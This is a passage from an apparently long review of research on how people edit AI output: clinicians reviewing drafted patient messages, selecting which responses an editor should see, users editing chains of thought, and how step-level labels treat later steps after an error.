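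| Method | Seconds per answer | Drafts changed | Seconds per changed draft | Seconds per unchanged draft (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 52.0 | – | – | – |
| Editing | 27.9 | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 50.2 | 21.0 |
| Instructing | 46.4 | 51 of 144 (35.4%) | 85.3 | 25.1 |

The mean of 27.9 seconds covers both the 34 drafts that doctors changed, which took about 50 seconds each, and the 110 they left as they were, which took about 21, so it doesn't measure how long an edit takes. Changed and unchanged drafts started at almost the same length, about 356 characters, so doctors probably spent about 21 seconds reading and deciding in both cases, and another 29 making the change when they made one. This split is rough, because a doctor may read a faulty draft more slowly than a good one.

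Editing a draft took nearly as long as writing an answer, so almost all the time editing saved came from drafts the doctors didn't change. Changing a draft through instructions added about 60 seconds. At that rate, instructing would be slower than writing if doctors changed more than about 45% of the drafts. The answers doctors wrote themselves were also much shorter than the edited ones, averaging 90 characters rather than 335, which makes the comparison with writing uneven.

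Doctors rated instructing as the least mentally and physically demanding of the three methods, although it took longer than editing. They also changed more drafts that way. This is what we would expect from the cost-benefit account if perceived effort matters more than time. However, the evidence is weak. If the answers were independent, a gap as large as 51 against 34 would occur by chance about 4% of the time, but they were not independent because the same nine doctors gave them all. The doctors may also have just wanted to try the less familiar method.

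In group discussions afterwards, doctors said that reading the drafts was itself work. One complained of "a maze of information in the AI answers" and said it wasn't trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add, where to add it and what to delete. Another said he edited only where he strongly disagreed. One draft told patients they could wash their hair after a week. He would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". A few others admitted to skipping small corrections, such as adapting advice to local practice, when the draft seemed good enough.

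Leaving the drafts alone doesn't seem to have done much damage. Other doctors from the group rated the answers without being told how their colleagues had produced them, and gave edited and instructed answers higher marks than written ones for accuracy, completeness and safety. They rarely rated an answer harmful, doing so 14 times for written answers, 7 for edited and 5 for instructed. But the raters may often have guessed the method, because an answer four times as long as another is easy to recognize as the model's work. Sharma and colleagues also worry that routinely accepting drafts will slowly change what doctors think is right, and one participant told them that the drafts "can manipulate our thinking".

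### When people can ignore the draft

The doctors in that study worked through a prepared list of general questions. In a working clinic, clinicians answer messages from particular patients, and they can also ignore the draft and write their own reply. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending them.

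Reported use of AI-drafted replies to patients varies with the hospital and with what counts as use. According to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts they received. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* covers 919 messages by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital, who started from the draft in 58% of cases. Only 43% of those replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's text, which is about a quarter of all the messages.

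The two sets of figures measure different things, so they don't establish that these clinicians are far harder to satisfy than the eye doctors. An eye doctor who deleted a draft and started again was counted as having edited it, while a clinician in New York who did so was counted as not having used it. A reply to one patient also depends on that patient's history, which a general answer about cataracts can leave out. Clinicians also disagree about what a draft needs. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate how much editing a draft will require, found such large differences in individual preference that it recommends adapting the model to each clinician.

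Drafts that nobody uses still take time to read. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and warns that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may cancel it out. If 20 seconds is 7%, a reply took nearly five minutes, more than five times as long as the eye doctors spent writing an answer themselves.

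### Predicting which answers an editor would change

If people leave most outputs alone, much of the time they spend reviewing produces no correction. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, propose a way to decide in advance which responses an editor should see. They call the decision edit discovery. The editor may be a person or a stronger AI system. Their rule sends a response z to the editor when

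η(z) > α + β · c(z)

The edit probability η(z) is the chance that the editor would change the response, and c(z) is the effort the editor needs to review it. The threshold α sets how selective the system is overall, while β raises the required edit probability for responses that take more effort to review when the editor's time is scarce. Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.1. A short factual answer with c(z) = 0.5 goes to the editor only if its edit probability is above 35%, and a long derivation with c(z) = 4 only if its edit probability is above 70%. If each has a 50% chance of needing an edit, the editor sees only the short answer.

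The clerk's rule has the same form. Dividing it by the loss, L, gives p > c/L, so β takes the place of 1/L. But β depends on how much editing time is available, and the rule that uses it has no term for the harm an error would do, which means a wrong drug dose and a misspelt name count as one edit each.

The system can fail by sending the editor a response that needs no change, which wastes the editor's time, or by skipping a response that needs an edit. Mirrokni and colleagues define the Type-I error as the share of sent responses that the editor confirms unchanged, and the Type-II error as the share of skipped responses that needed an edit. They minimize the Type-II error while capping the Type-I error and staying within a budget. In practice, only the Type-I error can be observed, because nobody reviews the skipped responses.

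The system therefore learns from the responses it sends to the editor. After each batch, it raises α if the editor confirmed more responses than the cap allows and lowers α if fewer. It sets β to zero unless the selected responses would exceed the budget. In the main version, a small language model turns each question and answer into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier uses them to estimate the edit probability. The classifier updates whenever the editor returns a verdict.

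The researchers tested this on answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to questions from four standard benchmarks. The answers came in 250 batches of ten, and the editor could see at most five per batch. For comparison, Llama itself chose which answers in each batch needed correction.

| Benchmark | Needed edits found: edit discovery | Needed edits found: Llama's choice | Selected answers that needed an edit: edit discovery | Selected answers that needed an edit: Llama's choice |
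|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 78.4% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 43.7% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 70.3% | 23.8% | 65.6% | 46.5% |
| PopQA (facts about lesser-known subjects) | 41.1% | 22.3% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 64.4% | 30.6% | 58.9% | 44.8% |

On MMLU-Pro and GPQA, Llama's choices were no more accurate than selection with random scores, where 46.6% and 46.4% of the selected answers needed an edit. On PopQA, edit discovery and Llama chose equally well, but edit discovery found more edits because it sent nearly twice as many answers to the editor.

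The learned classifier's advantage may be smaller in real use. Mirrokni and colleagues drew the batches from a fixed pool and then returned each answer to it. With 2,500 draws from the 500 problems in MATH-500, each problem came up about five times, so the classifier could have learned to recognize some answers it had already received a verdict on.

A larger limitation is that nobody edited any answers. The researchers counted an answer as needing an edit if it was wrong according to the benchmark. One person reviewed 200 answers and agreed with the benchmark on 96.5% of them. But the reviewer could see the correct answers, so the check didn't test whether someone without them would find the errors or bother to fix them. In these tests, η is in effect the probability that an answer is wrong. A human editor who missed or ignored errors would return those responses as "confirmed", and the classifier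 would then learn to send the editor fewer responses like them.

### Good, missed or not worth fixing

A log of edits doesn't show whether a person left an output unchanged because it was good, because they missed an error, or because they saw an error and thought it wasn't worth fixing.

Identifying the good outputs requires an independent judgement of their quality. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker, which found 0.27 errors per draft among the drafts that clinicians had used, against a comparison rate of 0.69. This suggests that clinicians tend to use the better drafts, but the evidence is weak because the researchers treated the result as a test of whether their checker worked. The checker still found about one error for every four drafts used, and the result doesn't show whether clinicians missed those errors, tolerated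 them or corrected them before sending.

*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a manual audit of 50 AI drafts of discharge notes, which found one invented passage and six omissions. The invented passage described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six doctors had each worked from that draft, and five removed the passage, while the least experienced left it in. For the omissions, the auditors checked 36 notes that doctors had written by hand for the same six cases, and 21 of those notes left out the same item as the AI draft. This suggests doctors leave some gaps in AI drafts because they don't consider the missing item important, although forgetting the item would have produced the same note.

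The audit could only use the errors the model happened to make. Researchers who plant errors in drafts, as Lim and colleagues planted them in chains, know beforehand which drafts are faulty and can count how many go out unchanged. That count excludes good drafts, but it doesn't separate errors people missed from errors they decided to leave.

To tell whether people missed an error or chose to leave it, researchers have to ask them what they saw or change what a correction is worth to them. When Vasconcelos and colleagues raised the pay, overreliance dropped, which shows that choice played a part in some of the wrong suggestions people had accepted at the lower rate. But that choice was mainly about whether to check, so people can miss an error because they judged that checking wasn't worth the effort. The eye doctor's remark about hair washing is direct evidence that he knowingly left something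 he would have put differently, but Sharma's team didn't count how often that happened.

Surveys don't explain much more about when people decide to change an output. Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking 70% of AI-drafted content on average, but the study could not determine whether they left the rest unchecked through sensible selection or complacency. People who trusted the tools more checked less completely, and people who had seen them make errors checked more completely, as one would expect if p is a person's own estimate of the chance of an error. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to draft consultation notes. About half (52%) called the errors insignificant or minor, which may be why 16% of the doctors corrected a tenth of their notes or fewer. Another 41% corrected nearly all their notes, although the largest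 group (44%) estimated that only 10–30% of notes had errors, so some doctors are probably changing notes that contain no error.

A better experiment would plant errors that vary in seriousness, let people edit freely, and then show them each error they had left and ask whether they had noticed it. The answers would matter even more for chains of thought than for letters to patients. Someone who corrects the product, 278, but leaves the discount at 27.8 may not have noticed that the discount depends on the product, or may have noticed and expected the model to recalculate it.

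## What kinds of change do people make?

People sometimes change a model's output for reasons other than correcting an error. In the pens order, replacing 278 with 288 corrects a calculation, which anyone can confirm by doing the multiplication. But a customer who decides to collect the pens and deletes the delivery charge is changing the order. Including delivery in the chain was correct for the original order.

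### Six kinds of change

The changes people make to a chain fall roughly into six kinds.

| Kind of change | Example from the pens order | Correct total afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a fact or calculation | Replace 278 with 288 | £264.20 |
| Adding a missing consideration | Add 20% tax to the total | £317.04 |
| Deleting an unwanted one | Remove delivery, because the customer will collect | £259.20 |
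| Changing an assumption | Apply the discount to delivery as well | £263.70 |
| Adjusting style | Write "twelve boxes" instead of "12" | £264.20 |
| Rerunning without editing | Have the model write a new chain | £264.20 |

The first and last examples start from the faulty chain, and the others start from the repaired one. Corrections, additions, deletions and new assumptions can leave later steps out of date. A change of style doesn't affect the calculation, and a rerun replaces every step.

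Corrections have a right answer that someone else can check. Additions and deletions often express what the person wants, but they can also repair an error, such as a delivery charge the model left out. Changes to assumptions can also express a preference or fix an error. For example, discounting the delivery is a mistake if the shop's terms exclude it from the discount, but it is up to the shop if the terms don't mention delivery.

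The edited text alone often doesn't show whether someone repaired an error or expressed a preference. Much of the research on editing reasoning uses tasks with no right answer, so it can show what people want to change but not how well they repair mistakes.

### Editing a chain about a moral dilemma

In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people edit DeepSeek R1's raw chain of thought. In their system, Hippo, GPT-4o divides the chain into topics and displays it as a tree, with each piece of reasoning in its own box and subtopics underneath. The tree grows one box at a time. Users can rewrite a box, add one, delete one along with everything under it, or have the model regenerate one. When they finish, R1 writes its answer from the edited chain.

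GPT-4o also marks passages where the user's circumstances or preferences matter, such as a line about what a traveller's budget might be. Hippo pauses at these passages so the user can comment, though the user may skip them. An early version paused at every box, which took too much of people's attention.

Sixteen people used both Hippo and a baseline that showed the AI's reasoning chain as ordinary, editable text. Being able to edit the baseline makes the comparison fairer than one with a read-only chain. The two tasks were moral dilemmas. In one, ageing parents can no longer manage their money but resent any help. In the other, a friend who often stays over eats your food without asking. The researchers varied which dilemma and which system came first.

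Neither dilemma has a right answer, and the edits that Pang and colleagues describe were mostly personal. One participant added that the friend had "toxic traits" and tended to "gaslight a little", and the answer then included advice on what to say if the friend gaslighted them. Another deleted several boxes as "just generic answers" and was pleased that the final response was shorter. According to the paper's abstract, Hippo helps people quickly identify and interrupt erroneous output, but the experiment did not measure how many errors people found.

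Pang's team describes the edits but doesn't count them by kind. All 16 participants commented at the pauses, and all of them regenerated or added content somewhere in the tree. Outside the pauses, they rarely changed anything while the tree was growing. One said that adding and deleting boxes was easy, "but I rarely wanted to edit a node". Some would have preferred to edit after the tree was complete or after seeing the answer. With the ordinary text, only four participants added their own experiences or opinions. The other twelve either deleted text or changed nothing. One participant said, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start."

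GPT-4o therefore strongly influenced where people edited the tree. This is useful for collecting preferences, because a passage about an unknown budget is easy to recognize as a question for the user. But the same method might miss an error like "96 × 3 = 278", because nothing in it sounds uncertain.

After each session, participants rated nine statements from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Ordinary text | Tree | p-value |
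|---|---|---|---|
| I could easily control the reasoning steps | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| I could make sense of the topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| The layout made the logic easy to understand | 3.44 | 6.00 | 0.009 |
| I was aware of the assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| I feel confident about my decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| I could see myself using this for important decisions | 4.00 | 5.25 | 0.089 |
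| I obtained useful insights | 5.38 | 6.06 | 0.135 |
| I am satisfied with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |
| I was cautious when reading the response | 3.56 | 4.31 | 0.267 |

With nine comparisons, one or two could easily reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by chance. After a strict correction, only the results for control and for making sense of the topics remain significant. The increase in confidence (p = 0.049) wouldn't be significant even after a lenient correction. People felt more in control with the tree, but they weren't clearly more satisfied with its output.

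The questionnaire had no questions about workload, so it's unclear whether editing the tree was harder than editing the text. One participant said the ordinary text took "a lot of cognitive effort to pay attention" to, and skimmed it in under a minute. The same person paid more attention to the tree but found it more engaging. Another took the frequent pauses as a sign that the model was "not that good". Eleven of the 16 participants said they rarely or never read a model's reasoning in daily life, so even their lighter use of the ordinary text may have been more than usual.

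Two participants later used Hippo for their own work, and both mainly added questions or facts. A neuroscientist who asked how the brain consolidates memories attached two follow-up questions to the tree. Hippo also paused at a line where the model had written that it was "a bit fuzzy" on a mechanism, but the neuroscientist didn't feel like supplying the answer. A financial analyst considering an acquisition added facts about the target company's market share. These are only two people, but the neuroscientist's question had answers that could be right or wrong, and even there the reported changes were extra questions.

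### Changing the reasoning without rewriting it

People can edit AI reasoning without typing. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that reasons about a decision using a report the user uploads. It generates the parts of its reasoning in a fixed order, including the purpose, the assumptions, a table comparing the options and the likely consequences. The user can change each part before the system generates the next, so later parts build on the user's changes.

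Users can edit the text of any part, switch individual assumptions on or off, or accept a rewrite that the system suggests. They can also use a slider to weight each criterion from 1 to 10 by importance. The system multiplies each option's scores by these weights and adds up the results. Suppose the pen supplier is choosing between two couriers. The first scores 9 for speed and 4 for price, and the second scores 5 and 7. With both weights at 5, the first courier wins by 65 to 60. If the clerk raises the weight of price to 8, the second wins by 81 to 77. This reverses the decision, but the edit distance is zero because the clerk hasn't changed any text.

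Chang and colleagues had 13 people each make two decisions from documents, one with Criticality and one with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and write a rationale for each. They report that participants steered and repaired the reasoning as it developed, and often preferred Criticality. Raters who didn't know which system a participant had used judged the Criticality rationales better. However, the two systems differed in much more than editing. Criticality linked its claims to passages in the report and coloured each part by quality, and either feature could have improved a rationale without any editing. With 13 participants, the result is only a first indication.

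Before building the system, the researchers showed mock-ups to five professionals who regularly make or advise on business decisions. All five liked having the reasoning in labelled parts, and one asked for "a way that I can step in and correct it". Four of the five preferred the system to recommend a specific change rather than ask questions to make them think harder. If users in general feel the same, many of the changes that such a system logs as human edits will be ones that the model proposed and the person approved with a click.

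### From rerunning to editing

In an ordinary text box, people often rerun the model without editing anything. In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2022) tested whether dividing a task into visible stages changes this, using LaMDA, a Google language model that predates ChatGPT. Their "AI chain" is not a chain of thought but a series of separate prompts, where each prompt's output becomes the next one's input.

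Twenty people at a large software company each did one of two tasks twice, once with the task split into stages and once in a single text box. Both versions used the same model, and people had up to 25 minutes each time. One task was turning blunt feedback on a presentation into a friendly review. Its first stage split the feedback into separate problems, the second suggested improvements for each problem, and the third combined everything into a paragraph. The other task was making English-French flashcards for a trip to Paris.

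Software compared the text before and after each run. It counted an edit as undoing if the person removed what the model had just written, as creating if they only inserted new text, and as curating if they changed the existing text in any other way.

| Behaviour | Text box | Visible stages |
|---|---|---|
| Reran the model without changing anything | 51% of runs | 36% of runs |
| Undid the last output | 45% of edits | 18% of edits |
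| Created new text | 14% of edits | 5% of edits |
| Curated existing text | 41% of edits | 77% of edits |

By a rough estimate that combines the two sets of percentages, curating rose from about a fifth of everything people did between runs to about half. Starting over, by rerunning or undoing, fell from nearly three quarters to about half.

Curating, though, includes changes to the instructions as well as to the model's output, so 77% isn't the share of edits that repaired a mistake. The figures also come from a weaker model than people use now. People have more reason to discard a model's outputs if many are wrong, so today's users might undo less, even in a plain text box.

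The participants' explanations will probably outlast the percentages. One participant tried to reproduce the stages inside the single text box and became "very nervous to edit anything" because they couldn't tell how an edit would affect the rest. Nine people felt more willing to make changes when they could confine them to one stage. People making flashcards often deleted irrelevant topics, such as education, at an early stage so that the model wouldn't write phrases about them later. Even with the stages, four participants weren't sure how a change would affect the final result.

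In this respect, a chain of thought is more like the single text box. Its steps may be numbered, but they form one text, and the user usually can't run one step without the others. The unease about editing might therefore apply to chains too, though Wu and colleagues didn't test that.

The extra editing didn't add much time. People averaged 14.6 minutes with the stages and 12.4 without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two independent raters preferred the results from the staged version in 85% and 80% of cases. Part of that preference is surely because the stages made the model's task easier, regardless of what people edited.

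### Facts and style in personal letters

The best evidence on how people mix corrections with changes made for taste comes from ordinary prose. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) had 81 people edit AI drafts of texts such as apologies, wedding vows and eulogies. Participants first listed the details they wanted to include. OpenAI's o4-mini then wrote a draft of about 150 words, which they edited for at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves. Each person edited four drafts, 324 in all, and wrote two other texts without help.

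Participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts, or roughly 100. This is surprisingly high, because the researchers had collected the details in advance so that people would only need to fix the style. But participants reported these corrections by ticking a box afterwards, which doesn't show how many facts they changed or whether the model had got them wrong. The researchers had also told people to invent the details to protect their privacy, so someone who changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call" may have been correcting the draft or improving the story.

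Stylistic changes ranged from single characters to whole paragraphs. The edited texts had five times as many contractions as the drafts. People replaced "cozy" with "comfortable" and "assistance" with "help", switched to British spelling, or added religious language to a eulogy. One person cut a flowery description of a generous spirit down to "an amazing man". Others added clichés. The average edit was 77 characters long, but a few very long edits raise that average.

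These examples are somewhat selective. The researchers examined about a fifth of the drafts by hand, leaving out those people had barely touched or almost completely rewritten, and favouring edits that made the text more like the person's own writing. They also excluded anyone who never edited a draft, so the study can't show how often people accept everything unchanged.

People missed a lot of what makes AI text recognizable. They removed 23% of the 254 em dashes, which many readers now associate with AI. Words such as "exploring" and "guiding" were far more common in the drafts than in people's own writing, but participants removed each only twice, out of roughly 15 to 30 occurrences. According to a program that compares writing styles, the edited texts were still closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote unaided. The participants, however, thought the edited texts sounded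 just as much like them as their unaided writing did.

Small edits could also clash with the surrounding text. In one set of wedding vows, the draft's "every quiet moment shared" became "every quiet and loud moments shared". The writer made the noun plural but kept "every", which no longer fits. Nobody will mind this in a speech, but a similar edit to a chain of reasoning could correct the product and leave the old discount after it.

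Baumler and colleagues measured workload with a modified version of the NASA-TLX. Participants found writing alone slightly more mentally demanding and effortful than editing, with differences of about 0.27 to 0.28 standard deviations. Of the 81 participants, 58 said they would prefer to edit an AI draft the next time personal style mattered.

### Do people add more readily than they delete?

People who edit chains may add too much and delete too little. Gabrielle Adams and colleagues, in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes* (2021), found that people trying to improve something tend to think of additions first. In one of their experiments, participants had to stabilize a Lego roof that rested on a single brick. Each brick they added cost them money, and the cheapest solution was to remove that single brick so that the roof sat directly on the structure below. More people found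 this solution when the instructions mentioned that removing bricks was free. In other experiments, people were more likely to miss such solutions when they were doing another mental task at the same time.

People in these experiments overlooked subtraction more than they rejected it, so a reminder helped. A delete button next to every step of a chain might work as a reminder too. But following a long chain is demanding, which could make people more likely to overlook a step they should delete.

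The studies of AI output don't settle the matter, because Pang's, Wu's and Baumler's teams didn't report additions and deletions separately. In Hippo, everyone added or regenerated something, but the pauses invited them to contribute. With the ordinary text, which had no such invitations, only four of the 16 typed in anything of their own. Anywhere from none to twelve people may have deleted something, since the paper groups them with those who changed nothing.

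In Wu's logs, undoing was more than three times as common as creating new text, both with and without the stages. Undoing here means discarding a paragraph the model has just written. Deciding that an existing text would be better without a paragraph counts as curating, along with most other edits, so the high rate of undoing doesn't necessarily show a preference for deleting.

The eye doctors in *Editing with AI* may have cut more than they added, since their edited answers were on average about 20 characters shorter than the drafts. AI drafts tend to be long, so there is often something to remove, whereas the Lego structure was small. The tendency to add that Adams and colleagues found may be weaker when people start with too much text.

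A system's design can also determine what kind of change its users make. Criticality automatically switches off assumptions that the uploaded report contradicts or doesn't sufficiently support. Doing nothing therefore means accepting a deletion, and users who want the assumption back have to switch it on again.

Baumler's team has published its drafts and the edited versions, so it would be fairly easy to count the words people inserted and removed. For chains, a researcher could plant two errors of equal size. One version of the pens order would leave out the £5 delivery charge and come to £259.20, and the other would charge it twice and come to £269.20. If people fixed the missing charge more often than the double one, that would suggest they overlook deletion as a fix in chains too. Some might correct the double charge by adding a line that subtracts £5.

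## Do people fix the wrong middle and leave the later steps alone?

According to Zhou and colleagues, a faulty chain of reasoning usually has a correct beginning, a middle with clear errors, and an ending that may follow a sensible method but inherits the earlier mistakes. They write that users mainly edit the middle and may then delete the ending, revise part of it, or leave it "unchanged due to cognitive effort".

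In the pens order, for example, a user who replaces 278 with 288 and stops there leaves a chain in which the pens cost £288 but the discount is still 10% of £278.

### How much of the pattern is chance

Part of this pattern would appear even if errors fell at random. Suppose every step has the same chance q of being wrong. As *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) points out, the position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution:

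P(first error at step t) = q(1 − q)^(t − 1)

If q, the chance that a step goes wrong, is 10%, about 24% of faulty five-step chains go wrong at the first step and 16% at the last. The other 60% have at least one correct step before the error and at least one step after it. For faulty twenty-step chains, that share is 87%. Real error rates vary from step to step, but nearly any long chain with a mistake will have correct steps before the error and more steps after it.

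The more informative part of the claim is about the ending. If the method in the ending is usually sound, the user only has to redo the calculations, but if the ending often contains new mistakes, updating the numbers won't be enough. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often either happens.

### The evidence behind the claim

They also give no figures for how often users deleted the ending, revised part of it or left it alone. A few paragraphs after describing these three outcomes, they write that users "typically delete subsequent content after edits". Both statements can be true if users usually delete the ending, but then a corrected middle followed by an out-of-date ending would be the exception.

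No measurements support the cognitive effort explanation either. Zhou and colleagues report a small user study that compares editing with correction by reply, but its results cover only time and satisfaction. They don't say how many people took part or what those people did with later steps.

Most of the corrections in the large experiments came from QAgent, a program that uses a language model to compare each answer with a reference solution and write feedback. The researchers built it after testing 400 science and maths problems by hand, and checked it against students from leading universities on 200 hard problems. In the published pseudocode, QAgent adds its feedback to the question and submits it again, so it never has to delete or keep the later steps of an old answer. We therefore can't tell from its results what people do with those steps.

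The data to settle the question may already exist. Zhou and colleagues say they trained the model that condenses edits on a large number of chains that people had edited. In another test, they used 617 edited chains from a set of Chinese university-entrance questions, though they don't say whether people or QAgent made those edits. If people did, counting how often the later steps were deleted, revised or left unchanged would give each share to within about four percentage points. But the paper's sample data contain only questions, and the planned release contains only questions and reference answers.

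No published log from 2025 or 2026 appears to fill this gap. Pang's team described people's edits to a reasoning tree but didn't track what happened to the steps that depended on the edited ones. Criticality builds its reasoning part by part, so the later parts don't exist yet when the user makes a change.

### Two weights on a string

The fullest example of an edit in *Deep Interaction* is a physics problem. Object A weighs 10 newtons (N), object B weighs 6 N, and a string over pulleys joins them. The problem asks for the reading on a spring scale and the resultant force on B. The model's chain has five steps:

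1. It lists the forces correctly, with each object's weight pulling down and the string pulling up.
2. It assumes that both objects are at rest or moving at constant speed, so the tension in the string must equal each object's weight. This gives 10 N for A and 6 N for B.
3. It notes that one string can't have two tensions, but then assumes that the system has reached a steady state.
4. It averages the two weights to get a tension of 8 N.
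5. It subtracts B's weight from that tension to get a resultant force of 2 N.

In fact, the heavier object pulls the lighter one and both accelerate. The net force on the pair is 10 − 6 = 4 N. B has 6/16 of the total mass, so the net force on B is 1.5 N, and the tension is 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 N. If the scale measures the tension, as in the model's reasoning, the right answers are 7.5 N and 1.5 N.

The user kept the first step and the opening of the second, and replaced the rest with short hints. The user wrote that A is heavier and carries B along with the same acceleration, and that a force of 4 N drives the motion and splits between the objects according to their mass. In the last hint, the user told the model to calculate the force on the rope. The user didn't work out either answer, and Zhou and colleagues report that the model then solved the problem in one attempt.

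This user replaced the ending with a shorter plan instead of leaving it alone or repairing it. That saves calculation, but the user has to know how the right solution goes, which takes more understanding than correcting a multiplication. Zhou and colleagues say the revision contained no additional computational hints, but it supplied the 4 N and the rule for dividing it, which is most of the solution.

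In this example, the user rewrote the ending but left part of the wrong middle in place. The edited chain keeps the mistaken claim from step 2 that the net force on each object must be zero, followed directly by hints in which the objects accelerate. The printed version trails off after the step 2 claim, so it's unclear whether the user also kept the two incompatible tensions.

The model's original ending doesn't fit the three-part pattern very well either. Step 5 uses a wrong number from an earlier step, but averaging the weights in step 4 is a new mistake that correcting step 2 wouldn't fix.

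The paper's other examples vary. In a problem about the hydraulic rod on a tipper truck, the person guiding the model corrects an angle, fills in the formula and asks the model to calculate the result. They give the cosine of the angle as 0.4034 instead of 0.4014, but the length still rounds to 1.89 metres. In a logic puzzle, the guidance is a comment asking the model to reconsider every option. Two further examples, one about cause and effect and one about a misread picture, are closer to the claim, because Zhou and colleagues describe the user as editing only the critical passage. The researchers chose these few examples to illustrate their method, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common each kind of edit is.

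### Why someone might leave the ending

If a proper count found that many people leave the ending unchanged, they might be saving effort, as Zhou and colleagues think. The clerk who prices orders might stop partway through a repair for the same reason.

However, effort doesn't fully explain why people would leave text they know is wrong, since they could delete it all with one drag of the mouse. They might want to keep the method or worry about removing something useful. Otherwise, they probably think the old ending does no harm.

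People could reasonably believe that correcting the middle is enough if they expect the model to rewrite the later steps. Users of *Deep Interaction* have good reason to expect this, since the system produces a new chain from their edit. It would be misleading to call their editing incomplete because they left the old steps alone.

People might also not notice that the later steps depend on the one they changed. In the pens chain, the arithmetic in the last three steps is still correct after the user changes the price, so checking each step on its own won't reveal the problem. The user has to compare each step with the earlier step its number came from.

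Lim's students understood in general that errors carry into later steps, but they hardly agreed on which step supported the others. People may therefore know that something later needs to change without knowing which steps.

The three explanations can also work together. A user might expect the model to rewrite the later steps and so never check which ones depend on the edit. If the model doesn't rewrite them, the user is left with out-of-date steps they don't know about.

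### Judging only up to the first error

The largest collections of human judgements about reasoning steps can't show what people do with the end of a solution, because the task often stops before they reach it. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people label steps in a model's solutions to competition maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, then used the labels to train a reward model that scores reasoning steps. After filtering, they had about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

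For most of the project, the task ended as soon as a labeller marked a step as negative. Lightman and colleagues did this partly to keep costs down. If the final answer is hard to check, deciding whether a solution is correct means finding its first mistake, so judging the remaining steps would be extra work. The researchers also wanted a fair comparison with training on final answers alone, and labels beyond the first mistake would have given the step-by-step method a larger advantage.

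This shows that stopping at the first error can be an efficient way to judge a chain. But it is weak evidence of what people would choose to do, because the labellers had no choice. They also had a different goal from someone editing a chain, who usually wants a correct final answer.

In an earlier phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, labellers could write their own step if every step the model suggested was bad. The solution then continued from a step labelled as good. Some solutions got stuck in a long series of reasonable but unhelpful steps, while others kept producing bad steps that needed constant supervision. The model suggested new steps as the labellers went along, so there was no old ending to deal with. Even so, one repair often wasn't enough, which suggests that fixing a step and leaving the rest to the model may not be enough either.

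Other projects treat the steps after an error differently. For *AutoPRM* (2024), people identified the first significant error, and every later step was then labeled "incorrect". *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols in biology, doesn't automatically count the unchanged steps after an error as wrong. The two projects' rules give different results for the original pens chain.

| Labelling rule | Wrong price (step 2) | Discount and totals (steps 3 to 5) |
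|---|---|---|
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | Not judged |
| Mark everything after the first error as wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Don't assume that later steps are wrong | Wrong | Judged separately |

How researchers label the later steps affects how many unrepaired errors they count. If someone corrects only the price, marking all later steps as wrong gives three unrepaired errors, while checking the arithmetic of each step separately gives none. A more useful rule would be to call a step out of date if it still relies on a value that the user has replaced.

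Researchers also define the first error differently. *LeanPRM* (2026), a system for checking mathematical proofs, marks the first step without a proper justification. ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors, counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. *LeanPRM* suggests that this difference may explain most of the gap between its system and the benchmark, but hasn't tested this directly. An edit that counts as repairing the first error in one study could therefore count as missing it in another.

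### Systems designed for local edits

Some systems are built on the assumption that the steps after an error will need replacing too. *Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs by Stepwise Correction* (2024) describes an automatic method that estimates how likely each step is to lead to the right answer. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the method rewrites that step and everything after it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), the model replaces the wrong step and then regenerates all the remaining steps.

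In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (2023), the system selects problems that probably need correction and asks a person to modify, add or delete single sentences in the model's chain of thought. The model then produces the answer. The system's designers asked for "local attention" to simple pieces of reasoning because they thought having people solve whole problems would take too much work.

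People who edit only the middle in such a system are doing what its designers asked. Its logs would contain many local edits, but these wouldn't be evidence that users had overlooked the later steps or found them too much work. So there is reason to doubt any explanation of editing habits that ignores what users have been told about the system.

### What research on revising essays adds

Long before language models, researchers studied why inexperienced writers tend to make small changes and neglect the rest of a text. Sommers (1980), in *Revision Strategies of Student Writers and Experienced Adult Writers*, compared 20 first-year university students with 20 experienced writers, including journalists, editors and academics. Everyone wrote three essays and rewrote each one twice. Sommers sorted their changes by type (deletion, substitution, addition or reordering) and by size, from a single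 word to a whole theme. She also interviewed the writers after they finished revising each essay.

The students mainly replaced and removed words. They worried about repeating a word but often didn't notice when they repeated an idea. Experienced writers made changes of every size and looked first for the shape of the argument. They most often changed whole sentences, usually by adding or deleting, and considered how each change would affect the rest of the essay.

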